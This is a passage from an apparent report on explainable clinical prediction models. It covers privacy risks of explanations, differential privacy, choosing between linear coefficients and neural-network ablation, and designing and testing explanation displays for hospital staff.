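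An explanation for one patient can also reveal that patient's own values, whether or not the patient was in the training data. For a linear model, this follows from the definition of a contribution. If age contributes 0.45, the coefficient is 0.03 per year and the reference age is 65, the patient must be 80. The review describes similar attacks that use Shapley values to recover a patient's values, exactly for linear regression and approximately for other models. A hospital should therefore protect a saved list of contributions as it protects the patient's record, even if the list shows no raw values. A screenshot of the list in a training presentation could disclose the patient's age and blood results.

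*Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) identifies overfitting as a main cause of membership inference and reports that higher-quality explanations can leak more information. Methods that alter a model's inputs are comparatively resistant because they test it on unrealistic cases, but those cases also make masking and shuffling less trustworthy as explanations. Overfitting is easier to address, since reducing it also improves predictions for new patients.

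### What added noise costs rare groups

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single person by adding calibrated random noise to a result or to the training of a model. The definition compares two datasets that differ by one patient's record. For every possible set of results,

probability with the record ≤ e^ε × probability without it

and the same holds with the two datasets exchanged. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 0.1, including a patient can make any result at most 1.1 times as likely. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and at ε = 10 it is about 22,000, which guarantees very little.

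The noise has to be large enough to hide one person, and it is the same size for large and small counts. A common method for counts adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4/ε, which is about 14 patients at ε = 0.1. Noise of that size might change the ward's 600 deteriorations to 586 or 614, which hardly matters, but it might change the 4 deteriorations among 12 patients to 18 or −10.

To train a private model, developers usually cap how far any one patient can change the weights, then add noise to each change. The cap affects unusual patients most, because the model fits them badly and would otherwise learn most from them. In a logistic regression, the noise ends up in the coefficients, so every list of contributions is noisy as well.

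In *Chasing Your Long Tails*, an early test on hospital data, Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues (2020) trained models on 21,877 intensive-care stays. Strong privacy lowered the AUROC for predicting death from 0.82 to 0.60 for a logistic regression (ε = 3.54) and from 0.79 to 0.53 for a neural network (ε = 2.65). The AUROC fell less for predicting a long stay, which is a much more common outcome. Even an ε of 350,000, which guarantees practically no privacy, lowered the regression's AUROC for death to 0.76.

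Suriyakumar and colleagues also estimated how much each training patient's record helped the predictions for other patients. Under strong privacy, the records of Black patients helped predictions for other Black patients much less. Standard fairness measures did not show this, probably because the models had become so poor for everyone that groups differed little.

More recent tests by Pareja Monturiol and colleagues show a similar loss of performance at strong privacy settings. At ε = 1, the AUROC of their logistic regression fell from 0.74 to 0.58 in the largest cohort. At ε = 10, it was 0.73 in that cohort, but in the cohort of 35 patients it was 0.67, compared with 0.75 without noise. They report no unequal effect between groups, and AUROC did not fall in another small cohort at ε = 10, so the evidence from the 35 patients is only suggestive. These AUROCs were also measured on patients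 in the training data.

Their own defence trains a substitute model on coarsened outputs of the original and scrambles its internal numbers. It made the cohort of 35 almost undetectable and reduced accuracy less than strong noise did. Unlike differential privacy, it offers no formal guarantee about what someone can learn from the model's predictions.

### Reporting on the smallest groups

A model is most likely to fail patients who are rare in its training data, so results for these patients are the most needed. But these patients also have the smallest counts, so their results are the first to be withheld for privacy.

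The loss is less serious for coefficients than it first appears. The condition with 12 patients and 4 deteriorations would need about three times as many admissions to pass every threshold in the table, which would mean about 12 deteriorations among 36 patients. Below that size, its coefficient was too uncertain to be very informative anyway.

By contrast, a few cases can be enough to show that a model fails. Suppose nine patients who needed an interpreter deteriorated and the model flagged only one of them. Even allowing for chance, it probably detects fewer than half of such cases. None of the four environments in the table would release the count of 1, and three would also withhold the 8 missed patients and the total of 9, so the published report could contain no warning of the failure.

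Merging categories is usually the best response, and OpenSAFELY advises researchers to consider it before withholding single cells. If clinicians agree that the rare condition acts much like a transplant, the analyst can combine its 12 patients with the 70 transplant patients in the training data, giving a group of 82 patients with 26 deteriorations. The report must not also give the 22 deteriorations among transplant patients, because readers could then subtract to find the 4 among patients with the rare condition. Merging is a mistake when the conditions affect risk in opposite directions, because the combined figure would describe neither. Adding data from earlier years or another hospital avoids that problem but takes longer.

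CMS lets organisations named in a data agreement view results below its threshold, and a hospital's safety committee could review small groups in the same way if its members have a right to see the data. The committee can then decide to switch off an alarm for a group, or have staff check those patients by hand, without publishing a count.

In a principles-based environment, the analyst can also ask for an exception. The sentence "the model missed most deteriorations among patients who needed an interpreter" reveals less than "1 of 9", and it contains what other hospitals need to know. OpenSAFELY considers rare exceptions when a result matters to a study's conclusions and the disclosure risk is very low. Raising the issue early helps, since the North East and North Cumbria environment asks researchers to describe their expected outputs when they apply for access.

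Analysts should mark any result they withhold. OpenSAFELY's convention is to print "[REDACTED]" in the cell and keep the category's name, so that readers can see which group is missing. A note should distinguish "withheld to protect privacy" from "too few patients to judge" and "no difference found".

At the bedside, too, a note that a coefficient comes from few past patients should give a range, such as "fewer than 20". An exact count of 12 beside a coefficient of 2.07 could help a reader identify the 4 patients who deteriorated.

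## Choosing between coefficients and group ablation

A hospital may not need a neural network even where privacy rules permit one. If a linear model predicts well enough, the hospital can use its coefficients, which describe the model exactly, instead of ablating a network.

### Whether the neural model is needed

Most hospital models use tables of measurements, diagnoses and test results. On such data, a more complex model's AUROC is often a few hundredths higher than a simpler model's, and sometimes lower. The table below compares logistic regression with gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

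The figures come from five studies. *A Domain-Structured Ensemble Framework for Perioperative Outcome Prediction* (2026) covers surgical outcomes. *Explainable Machine Learning for Sepsis Outcome Prediction* (Muşat, Bunea and colleagues, 2026) covers predicting which patients with sepsis would die in a Bucharest hospital. *Identifying Systemic Lupus Erythematosus From Serum Proteomic Profiles Using Machine Learning* (Hocaoǧlu, Das and Sawalha, 2026) covers detecting lupus from blood proteins. *Predictors of Six-Month Functional Outcome After Chronic Subdural Hematoma Surgery* concerns recovery from bleeding around the brain, and *An interpretable multimodal machine learning model integrating transvaginal ultrasound and clinical features* concerns cancer of the womb lining.

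| Prediction | Logistic regression | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes of surgery | 0.81 to 0.82 | 0.849 |
| Death with sepsis, 40 blood tests | 0.898 | 0.920 |
| Death with sepsis, 50 blood tests | 0.885 | 0.839 |
| Lupus | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Recovery after bleeding around the brain | 0.881 | 0.885 |
| Cancer of the womb lining | 0.906 | 0.871 |

The sepsis result reversed when the researchers went from 40 tests to 50, because they kept only patients who had received every test. The extra tests cut the data from 24 per cent of hospital stays to 9 per cent, or about 1,070 stays, which is too few for flexible models. In the womb study, the tree-based ensembles scored 0.97 to 0.99 on the patients they were trained on but only 0.87 to 0.89 on new ones, while logistic regression scored 0.906 on both.

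Comparisons between studies are much weaker evidence. *The Ceiling Is in the Channel* (2026) gives typical AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.80 for logistic regression and 0.84 to 0.88 for neural networks, but warns that the diseases, patients and features also differ. Two reviews reach opposite results. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy*, on stroke, gives averages of 0.83 for regression and 0.81 for machine learning. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak*, on stomach surgery, gives 0.775 for regression and 0.846 for machine learning, but includes only two machine-learning studies.

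A developer who compares a neural network with an untuned regression will exaggerate what the network adds. Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues (2026), in *TabBioMed*, compared 21 models on 94 biomedical datasets, from hospital records to gene measurements. They rescaled the results so that the worst model on each dataset scored 0 and the best scored 1. A basic linear model averaged 0.54, but linear models with a tuned ridge or lasso penalty averaged 0.76, close to the 0.80 of an ordinary neural network. The best neural design averaged 0.86.

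### Where neural models lead

Neural networks are easier to justify when the data include sequences of events, images or signals, which a table of features summarises badly. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, trained a transformer at Epic to predict the next event in the records of 118 million patients. For worsening heart failure within two years, it had an AUROC of 0.827, compared with 0.788 for the best model trained for that task alone. But it did worse than the single-task models on all eight outcomes for patients treated for high cholesterol, including stroke within a year (0.815 against 0.855). A transformer that had not been trained on millions of other records generally did worse than boosted trees.

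A neural network can also supply features to a simpler model. *Detecting Structural Heart Disease from Electrocardiograms via a Generalized Additive Model* (2026) reports that a logistic regression with seven clinical features improved substantially after the researchers added 71 predictors that a neural network derived from each patient's ECG. The regression still has coefficients, but staff cannot check by hand how the network derived those 71 predictors from the ECG.

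Sometimes a model can use one good measurement instead of the image. *Preoperative kidney tumor risk estimation with AI* (Barros, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to predict which patients would be candidates for further treatment after kidney tumour surgery. The winning entry used medical history and the tumour's size, but not the scans, and had an AUROC of 0.84. Barros and colleagues then trained logistic regressions on one feature group at a time. Tumour size and a score for the tumour's complexity reached 0.78 alone, compared with 0.76 for all the features together. The other four groups ranged from 0.43 to 0.61.

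They also tested a transformer first trained on data from UK Biobank, a large British health study. Without tumour size, the transformer scored 0.62 and logistic regression 0.53. A regression using tumour size alone did far better than either. With only 103 test patients, 0.76 and 0.78 are effectively tied, but the gain from tumour size is too large to dismiss. The ward's developers should likewise try adding the oxygen flow rate to their regression before deciding they need a network.

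### Improving the linear model

Developers can also use a complex model to find out what their simple model lacks. Yan and Tsaftaris (2026) tried this on the records of 220,341 people aged 50 or over in Lothian, Scotland. Within a year, 3.9 per cent of them had a fall or related injury. The simple model was a Cox regression, which predicts how soon an event will happen. It adds up weighted features as logistic regression does, but the total describes the logarithm of the event rate instead of the log-odds.

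The researchers trained a forest of decision trees on the same records and used SHAP to find patterns that the Cox regression could not represent. They then dropped 15 of the regression's 59 features and added nonlinear terms for age, frailty, body mass index and local deprivation. They also let the effects of frailty, stroke, osteoporosis and one class of diuretics vary with age.

Concordance rose from 0.715 to 0.719. Concordance, which resembles the AUROC, is the probability that the model gives the higher risk to whichever of two patients falls first. The interval for the gain, 0.001 to 0.007, excludes zero, but a gain that small would hardly change anyone's care. The method was more useful when the researchers started with all 409 available features. Concordance then rose from 0.713 to 0.722, calibration improved, and the number of coefficients and similar parameters fell from 423 to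 129.

An earlier version of the work, *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* (Yan, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026), gives an idea of how much of a complex model's advantage this approach can recover, though it used a different cohort and follow-up. The forest scored 0.820, the plain Cox regression 0.805 and the improved one 0.815, so the changes closed two-thirds of the gap. But they included 221 interactions, far too many for a nurse to read in a list of contributions, whereas the later model has four.

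### How big a lead is worth having

A gain in AUROC is easier to weigh against a loss of clarity when it is converted into a number of patients. Suppose each ward model is limited to 300 alarms among the 3,000 test patients, and the network detects 96 of the 180 deteriorations while the regression detects 90. The hospital can then decide whether detecting six more deteriorations per 3,000 patients justifies an explanation that staff cannot check.

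The comparison should use the threshold the ward will use. *The Ceiling Is in the Channel* describes two datasets on which a neural network ranked people well but made poor yes-or-no decisions at its threshold.

A difference that is not statistically significant does not prove that two models are equally good. The study of bleeding around the brain had 78 patients and could reliably detect only AUROC differences of about 0.031 or more, but the largest difference between its models was 0.015. The hospital should decide beforehand on the smallest difference that would matter, then check whether the interval around the measured difference excludes differences that large.

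### Comparing the explanations

| | Coefficients of a linear model | Group ablation of a neural model |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of effect | The sign gives it, unless the feature has a curve or an interaction | A fall in accuracy has no direction; the change in one patient's risk does |
| Detail for one patient | One contribution per feature, which add up in log-odds | One effect per group, which may not add up |
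| Faithfulness to the model in use | Exact | Masking is exact for the stated replacement values; refitting describes a different model |
| Computing cost | Almost none after training | One extra run per group for masking, many for shuffling, new training for refitting |
| Checking by hand | Multiplication and addition | Not practical, but staff can rerun the model with changed inputs if the software allows it |

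Most of these differences come from the models, not the methods. In a linear model, masking a group with the reference patient's values changes the log-odds by exactly the sum of that group's contributions. For the 80-year-old on oxygen, breathing contributed 1.0 and oxygen 0.8, so masking both lowers the log-odds by 1.8 and the risk from 22 to 4.5 per cent. A hospital can therefore show the same kind of group display for either model and add a breakdown by feature when the model is linear.

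Computing time rarely determines which method to choose. In tests by Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues, the median training time per 1,000 records was 0.04 seconds for a ridge model and 11 seconds for an ordinary neural network. At those speeds, training on the ward's 7,000 admissions ten times with all the features and ten times without each of the four groups would take about 15 seconds for the regression and 65 minutes for the network. Retuning the network each time would take much longer. Masking requires no retraining and is fast enough to run at the bedside.

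Being able to check a result by hand matters most when somebody disputes it. Few nurses will multiply 20 coefficients by a patient's values during a shift, but a doctor investigating a missed deterioration can do it in a spreadsheet and find, for example, that the software recorded a temperature in the wrong unit. With a neural network, the doctor can change the temperature and see the new risk, but has to trust the software to calculate both the original risk and the new one.

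### Why rankings do not compare across methods

Researchers often train several models and report an importance ranking for each. Muşat and colleagues calculated importance differently depending on the kind of model. For logistic regression, they used the absolute size of the standardised coefficients. For random forests and gradient boosting, they used a tree score, which measures how much a feature's splits improve the separation between patients who died and those who lived. For a support vector classifier, another kind of non-linear model, they used shuffling.

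Coefficients and tree scores have different units, and converting them to ranks does not make them comparable. Suppose sodium ranks 20th by coefficient and third by tree score. Both low and high sodium can be signs of serious illness, so the best straight line may be nearly flat, while a tree can use both ends of the range. The two models may therefore use sodium differently. But tree scores tend to favour features with many distinct values, so the scoring method alone could have moved sodium up the list. An analyst who changes the model and the scoring method together cannot tell which caused the difference in rank.

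A fair test applies the same ablation to both models. The analyst uses the same groups, patients, data splits and measure of accuracy, and tunes each model with equal care. Refitting suits this purpose because it compares what each type of model can learn from the same data. The ward's results might look like this:

| Features | Regression AUROC | Network AUROC | Network's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
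| All four groups | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Without vital signs | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| Without laboratory tests | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.02 |
| Without history | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Without nursing notes | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.02 |

The network's lead over the regression disappears only when the vital signs are removed. If this pattern holds up in repeated runs, the network is probably capturing curved relationships or interactions among the vital signs, such as the danger of both low and high body temperatures. The developers can add terms for these effects to the regression and compare the models again. To compare two models already in use, the analyst should mask or shuffle the same groups of inputs in both.

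The lupus study came closer to a fair comparison, since Hocaoǧlu and colleagues applied several methods to the same protein measurements from 44,173 people in UK Biobank, 383 of whom had lupus. They ranked the proteins in a single boosted-tree model by SHAP, by how often the trees used each one, and by how much each one reduced the training loss. The top 20 by SHAP shared 16 proteins with the ranking by use but only 10 with the ranking by loss. The protein SCARB2 came first in two of the rankings and galectin-9 in the other.

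The researchers then retrained the trees, leaving out one at a time the 32 proteins that had reached any top 20. They measured accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve, which suits rare outcomes and was 0.42 for the full model. Removing SCARB2 lowered it by 0.024, and removing SOD2 lowered it by 0.021. No other removal lowered it by more than 0.011, partly because correlated proteins can replace one another.

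They reported only coefficients for the logistic regression, and a third of these were nonzero. In the trees, 85 per cent of proteins had a nonzero SHAP value. A lasso penalty sets many coefficients to zero by design, so this gap does not show that the trees found more relevant proteins. Repeating the 32 refits with the regression would have shown whether SCARB2 matters more in one model than in the other.

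The trees had an AUROC of 0.98 for patients taking drugs that act on the immune system and 0.82 for the others, so some of the important proteins may reflect treatment instead of the disease. Even complete agreement between methods would not have ruled this out.

### Borrowing coefficients from another model

The coefficients of a separate logistic regression don't explain a network's predictions to staff. They are easy to read, but the contributions they give add up to the regression's prediction, not to the network's prediction that raised the alarm.

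The toy network, in which fast breathing and nurses' comments raise the risk only in combination, shows what can go wrong. Suppose an analyst fits a linear formula directly to the network's log-odds, using equal numbers of patients with 20 or 26 breaths a minute and with no comments or three. The best fit is

log-odds = −3.75 + 0.25 × (respiratory rate − 20) + 0.5 × number of comments

This formula explains two-thirds of the variance in the network's log-odds. For a patient with 20 breaths and three comments, it gives the comments a contribution of 1.5, although they have no effect on the network's prediction for that patient. For a patient with 26 breaths and three comments, the formula gives a risk of 32 per cent and the network gives 50 per cent.

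Anyone who wants to use a stand-in should first measure how closely its predictions match the network's. An average over all patients is a poor guide, because most patients are at low risk and both models agree about them. Suppose the two models raise these alarms among the 3,000 test patients:

| | Stand-in raises an alarm | Stand-in raises no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Network raises an alarm | 120 | 80 |
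| Network raises no alarm | 70 | 2,730 |

The models agree on 2,850 patients, or 95 per cent, but the stand-in would have raised only 120 of the network's 200 alarms. For the other 80, a nurse who asked about the alarm would get an explanation of the stand-in's prediction, which was too low to trigger one. If the network is more accurate, its advantage comes from the patients on whom the two models disagree, and those are the patients for whom the explanation is least reliable.

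The analyst should then compare the explanations patient by patient, measuring the share of the top three features that appear in both lists and the share of those common features that have the same sign. A rank correlation covers the whole list, but the order of many unimportant features can dominate it. Chance also produces some overlap. Two random lists of three from the ward's 20 features would share 15 per cent of their entries on average, and two random choices of the top group out of four would match 25 per cent of the time.

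Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, measured agreement of this kind on data from two Australian hospital studies. They compared explanations of a neural network and boosted trees with each other and with the coefficients of a logistic regression. For predictions of deterioration, the methods agreed on the most important feature for 84 per cent of patients, on the top two, in either order, for 20 per cent, and on the top three for less than 3 per cent. For readmission, they agreed on the top feature for 55 per cent and on the top two for less than 1 per cent. A borrowed explanation might therefore give the right main reason quite often, but the rest of the list is likely to differ.

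Correlated vital signs can make explanations seem to disagree more than they do, since low oxygen saturation and high oxygen flow may point to the same problem. Agreement between explanations does not prove that they are right. Brankovic and colleagues checked whether the top feature matched the vital sign that later triggered the hospital's alert. It did for 69 to 73 per cent of the network's correct predictions, depending on the method, but for only 48 per cent of the trees' correct predictions, largely because length of stay was often the trees' top feature.

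A stand-in is acceptable as a rough description of the network across the whole ward if it is clearly labelled as a separate model. It should not be used to explain an individual alarm.

### Additive models and Shapley values

An additive model replaces each straight line in a logistic regression with a curve:

log-odds = a + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Training determines the shape of each curve, which the hospital can print as a chart. For sodium, the curve might be at 0 for a normal result and rise to 0.5 at both extremes. A nurse can read sodium's contribution from the chart and add it to the others, so the explanation remains exact.

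A sum of separate curves cannot represent features that matter only in combination, which is the main objection to additive models. In the earlier falls analysis by Yan and colleagues, adding curved terms alone left the concordance at 0.805, while adding interactions alone raised it to 0.811. Developers can add a few interactions to an additive model, but each one needs a two-way chart, and a model with many interactions becomes as hard to read as the one it was meant to replace.

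Shapley values for single features require no change to the network and give more detail than four group effects. The main objection is that staff may mistake a feature's share of the credit for the effect of changing that feature. In the toy network, breathing's share was 23 points, but changing it had an effect of 45 points. Staff also cannot check the shares by hand, and the shares depend on the reference values and on how the software treats correlated features.

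### A decision procedure

1. Find out which models the data environment permits and which ones can leave it. If it bars neural networks, use a linear or additive model.
2. Write down who will read the explanation and what they will decide with it. A nurse needs an explanation of the current prediction, while a manager planning data collection needs a refitting result.
3. Train a good linear model, with a tuned penalty, sensible curves and any important measurement that is missing. Train boosted trees and the network on the same patients.
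4. Before looking at the results, set the smallest lead that would justify a model staff cannot check, expressed as extra deteriorations caught at the ward's number of alarms. If the interval rules out a lead that large, use the linear model and show contributions. If the result is unclear, use the linear model while collecting more data.
5. If a complex model has a worthwhile lead, refit it and the linear model without each group in turn. Where the lead depends on one group, add curves or interactions for that group to the linear model, or try an additive model, and compare again.
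6. If the lead remains, use the complex model and explain its alarms by masking groups for the individual patient. Choose the boosted trees if they do as well as the network, since they usually take less time to train. Use masking or shuffling over all test patients to describe the model to a committee.
7. State the method and the reference or replacement values beside every result, and do not rank one model's coefficients against another model's ablation scores.

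## Presenting the explanation to staff and testing whether it helps

Once a hospital has chosen a model and a way to explain it, someone must decide what appears on the screen. Clinicians can say in interviews what they want to see, but only an experiment can show whether the display improves their decisions, because people can like a display that makes their decisions worse.

### What clinicians say they need

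For a 2019 paper, Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians who worked in intensive care or the emergency department at a children's hospital in Toronto. The clinicians wanted to see the features behind a prediction so that they could compare them with their own judgement and justify their decisions to colleagues and patients. They also asked for a measure of certainty and a warning when the model lacked part of a patient's history. They accepted that a model would sometimes be wrong, as long as they could tell why it fell short.

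Those clinicians were discussing hypothetical tools, but Thai (2026) interviewed 27 nurses and other clinicians at Singapore General Hospital who had used a real one, CARES-ML. It predicts death within 30 days of surgery and intensive care stays of more than 24 hours, and the hospital has used it routinely since 2023. Users thought it promising for ambiguous cases but saw little benefit in routine ones. They found its inputs opaque, and a high score came with no clear instruction about what to do or who should do it. Listing each input's contribution to the score would have addressed only the complaint about inputs.

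Mingels (2026) found a similar emphasis on action in a new analysis of 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use an output in their existing work, while the experts talked more about technical characteristics and performance figures. A developer who writes the explanation without consulting staff is therefore likely to include the wrong information.

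In the interviews closest to the ward example, described in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues showed seven doctors and seven nurses from intensive care in Australia the output of a model that warns of deterioration up to eight hours ahead. Each alert came with three factors. For one patient, they showed two lists produced by different explanation methods. The vital sign that later triggered the hospital's alarm was the top factor in one list and missing from the other.

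The disagreement did not trouble the participants much. Most said they would use an alert as a prompt to examine the patient, whichever factors it listed, and six said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. But every prediction they saw was correct, so the interviews can't show how they would have reacted to a false alarm with a convincing list of factors.

Participants also expected explanations to matter more to junior staff, and more in the first months, before staff had seen how often the alerts were right. A hospital could therefore show the full list at launch and later let experienced staff hide it.

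### A display for a children's intensive care unit

*A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations* (Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser, 2020) describes in unusual detail how staff comments changed a display. The display explained predictions from a random forest that used 146 features to estimate a child's risk of dying in hospital. The model had an AUROC of 0.94, but the test compared children 24 hours before death with surviving children at discharge, which is easier than predicting which very sick children will die.

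The researchers made five prototypes, all based on Shapley values. Some listed features individually, and others combined all the features from one measurement, such as blood pressure. One gave the risk as odds, and the others gave it as a probability. Most showed contributions as horizontal bars on either side of a central line, and one used a force plot, which joins the contributions along a single strip. Twenty-one nurses and doctors discussed the prototypes in three focus groups, each lasting about 90 minutes.

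Everyone preferred percentages and grouped features, which took less effort to read. Nurses tended to want a simple, fixed display organised by type of assessment, with information they could act on or use to justify calling a doctor. Doctors preferred to explore the details themselves. Some participants found the force plot confusing.

The participants also wanted the baseline risk to be more prominent. A predicted risk of 40 per cent worried them more if they knew the baseline was 2 per cent. They asked to see the trend in risk, because a patient whose risk has just risen may need attention sooner than one whose risk has been high for days.

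Staff suggested several wording changes. For example, one feature appeared as "Cr change from min > 0.35", meaning that creatinine had risen by more than 0.35 from its lowest value. Staff wanted something plainer, such as "Cr has increased since minimum value", together with the lowest and current values.

They also needed to know about treatment. A low score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness, can produce a high predicted risk. The score is much less alarming if staff have sedated and paralysed the child, but the explanation alone would not show whether they had.

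The final design shows the predicted and baseline risks as percentages at the top. Below them are bars for groups of features, which expand to show the individual features. A table gives each feature's value, direction of change and contribution, and graphs show the original measurements over time. When a user selects a bar, the software highlights the matching row of the table and opens the relevant graph, with the points the model used marked. The design leaves out treatments because the researchers expected staff to view it inside the electronic record, where that information is easy to find.

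Barda and colleagues collected opinions about prototypes but did not measure decisions. Their results are good evidence about what staff find readable, but not about whether the display makes care safer.

### Designing the list

The designer first has to choose what gets its own line in the explanation, and it should be something staff already recognise. All six clinicians consulted for *VBridge* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2021) wanted related features grouped, because developers often turn one series of heart rates into an average, a spread and a slope. On the ward, "kidney tests" is a better line than separate ones for urea and creatinine, whose individual coefficients are also unstable. If the model is linear, the display can show the single features when someone opens the group. For a neural network explained by masking, the group may be the smallest unit the hospital can report.

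Every list also needs a stated reference patient, and the public documents on the Epic Deterioration Index do not give one. Staff often ask for normal ranges too. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular staff liked bar charts of SHAP values once someone had explained the axis, but they asked for lines marking normal values.

A normal range and a reference patient can conflict. If the reference patient takes 24 breaths a minute, as might happen on a respiratory ward, a patient who takes 22 gets a negative contribution for breathing. Staff would then see a value above the normal range marked as lowering the risk. A reference patient whose values are all normal avoids this.

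Three to five lines are usually enough. Half of the participants in the study by Rahman and colleagues asked for explanations that were simple, concise and optional. A last line should give the combined contribution of everything else, so that readers can tell how much of the difference from the reference patient the list covers. Large contributions can cancel out within that line, so the software should let staff expand it.

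The designer has to decide whether the explanation should include features that lower the predicted risk. Four of the six clinicians who worked with Cheng and colleagues looked only at the factors that raised it most, and two wanted both. Leaving out a large negative contribution can hide something a doctor should know. For example, if a missing lactate test lowered the estimate, the sensible response may be to order the test.

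Each line should link to the record entry behind it, with the time of the measurement. One clinician in the *VBridge* study said finding the original data by hand would take 10 to 20 minutes. A link also lets staff spot a faulty reading, for example from a loose sensor. Where the trend matters, the link should open a graph. In *Clinician preferences for explainable AI in critical care*, clinicians judged a heatmap of SHAP values with trends over time to be the most useful display for decisions about putting patients on a ventilator.

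Short sentences can help as much as charts. *CHiRPE* (2026) tested explanations for a system that analyses clinical text, and found that experts rated symptom charts with a brief written summary highest and bars for individual words lower. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with removing single features for a cancer-risk model, and found that the format of an explanation often mattered more than its content.

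Fluent text can mislead staff about how a model made its prediction. Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, asked 32 US clinicians, most of them nurses, to compare four ways of explaining a prediction of death in hospital. Fifteen preferred written reasons and 12 preferred words highlighted by LIME. The researchers had removed examples with obvious errors before the survey. GPT-4, a general language model, wrote the reasons after reading the admission note and the prediction, which came from a different model. The reasons could therefore be medically sensible but unrelated to how that model made its prediction. A hospital can avoid this mismatch by inserting the contributions it has calculated into fixed sentences.

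Finally, the display needs a warning beside the list that a feature may influence the model's prediction without causing the outcome. *Cardiotoxicity of Anthracyclines and HER2‐Targeted Therapies* gives this caution about features with high SHAP values. The warning belongs on the display because few people will look for it in a manual during a shift.

### Two explanations of one alarm

The patient with pneumonia from the invented ward is 78, takes 26 breaths a minute and has three nurse comments on oxygen readings. Suppose the ward's logistic regression gives this patient a risk of 25 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for the reference patient, whose log-odds are −3.5. Breathing rate adds 1.0 to the reference patient's log-odds, the comments 0.9, age 0.4 and the other 17 features 0.1 in total, which brings the log-odds to −1.1.

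This is a good explanation of the alarm:

> This patient's estimated risk of death, cardiac arrest or an unplanned move to intensive care in the next 48 hours is 25 per cent, compared with a ward average of 6 per cent. A 65-year-old with 16 breaths a minute, normal blood tests and no comments on oxygen readings would have an estimated risk of 3 per cent. This patient's estimate is higher than that mainly because of a respiratory rate of 26 a minute at 05:40 (large increase; open graph), three nurse comments on oxygen readings since midnight (large increase; open comments) and age 78 (smaller increase). Everything else together made little difference. The model does not use the oxygen flow rate. These factors explain the estimate, not the patient's illness, so changing one of them may not make the patient safer.

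This one uses the same prediction and the same contributions, but it is misleading:

> High risk (25 per cent) caused by rapid breathing (42 per cent), nurse comments (38 per cent) and age (17 per cent). Oxygen saturation is normal. Correct the modifiable factors to reduce the risk.

The second version's figure of 42 per cent is correct as breathing's share of the rise in log-odds, but a reader who sees it beside a risk of 25 per cent could easily take both as chances of something happening. Without the ward average, some readers will also think 25 per cent is low, although it is about four times the usual risk.

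The word "caused" turns a description of the formula into a claim about the patient. The advice that follows is worse, because staff could lower the estimate without helping the patient. Deleting the three comments would lower it to 12 per cent and leave the patient just as ill. A sedative that slowed the breathing to 16 breaths a minute could kill the patient, yet it would lower the estimate to 11 per cent.

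The statement "Oxygen saturation is normal" is true but falsely reassuring, because the reading stays normal only while a nurse keeps turning up the oxygen. A better explanation tells staff that the model leaves out the oxygen flow rate and refers them to the comments, where the increases are recorded.

The words "large" and "smaller" need fixed meanings. The hospital could use "large" for any contribution of at least 0.7, since 0.7 roughly doubles the odds. It would be better to use percentages only for risks.

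### Effects on accuracy

To find out what an explanation adds, researchers have to compare a prediction alone with the same prediction plus an explanation. If they compare the explained prediction only with unaided judgement, any improvement may come from the prediction alone.

A large randomised trial published in 2023 compared AI predictions alone with predictions accompanied by explanations. In the trial, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely the cause was to be pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, their accuracy was 73.0 per cent. A standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points when it gave only predictions and by 4.4 points when it also gave explanations. The explanations were based on chest X-rays, so the result is only indirect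 evidence about explanations that list factors.

Two other image studies found the same pattern. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked ten sonographers to estimate the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound scans. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans.

| Task | Clinician alone | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
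|---|---|---|---|
| Causes of respiratory failure, accuracy | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Brain scans, accuracy | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Age of pregnancy, average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |

In each case, the prediction brought most of the improvement. The further gain from the explanation was not statistically significant for the neurosurgeons or the sonographers. Some sonographers did worse with explanations than without them, which the average doesn't show.

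Evidence about tables of clinical data is much more limited. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* reports a comparison at a hospital that had used the system since December 2022. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 patients with no AI, with a recommended dose, and with a recommended dose plus an explanation. The researchers counted a choice as correct if it changed the dose in the same direction as an expert panel and came within 20 per cent of the panel's dose. The improvement was slight and not statistically significant.

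*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) tested a display on kidney specialists and obstetricians. The display showed a graph of risk over time and a ranking of features. Accuracy was 10 per cent higher with the system than without it, but a difference of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.62). The average time per case hardly changed. Clinicians with up to five years' experience were about 32 per cent faster, but there were only three of them. The study compared the whole system with no AI, so even a clear benefit would not have shown that the ranking helped.

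In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format*, Pálfi and colleagues (2023) showed GPs a chart of feature weights based on regression coefficients. The chart did not increase the GPs' trust in the algorithm or their use of it. Pálfi and colleagues suggested that the GPs may have found the chart hard to understand, which a short comprehension test would have revealed.

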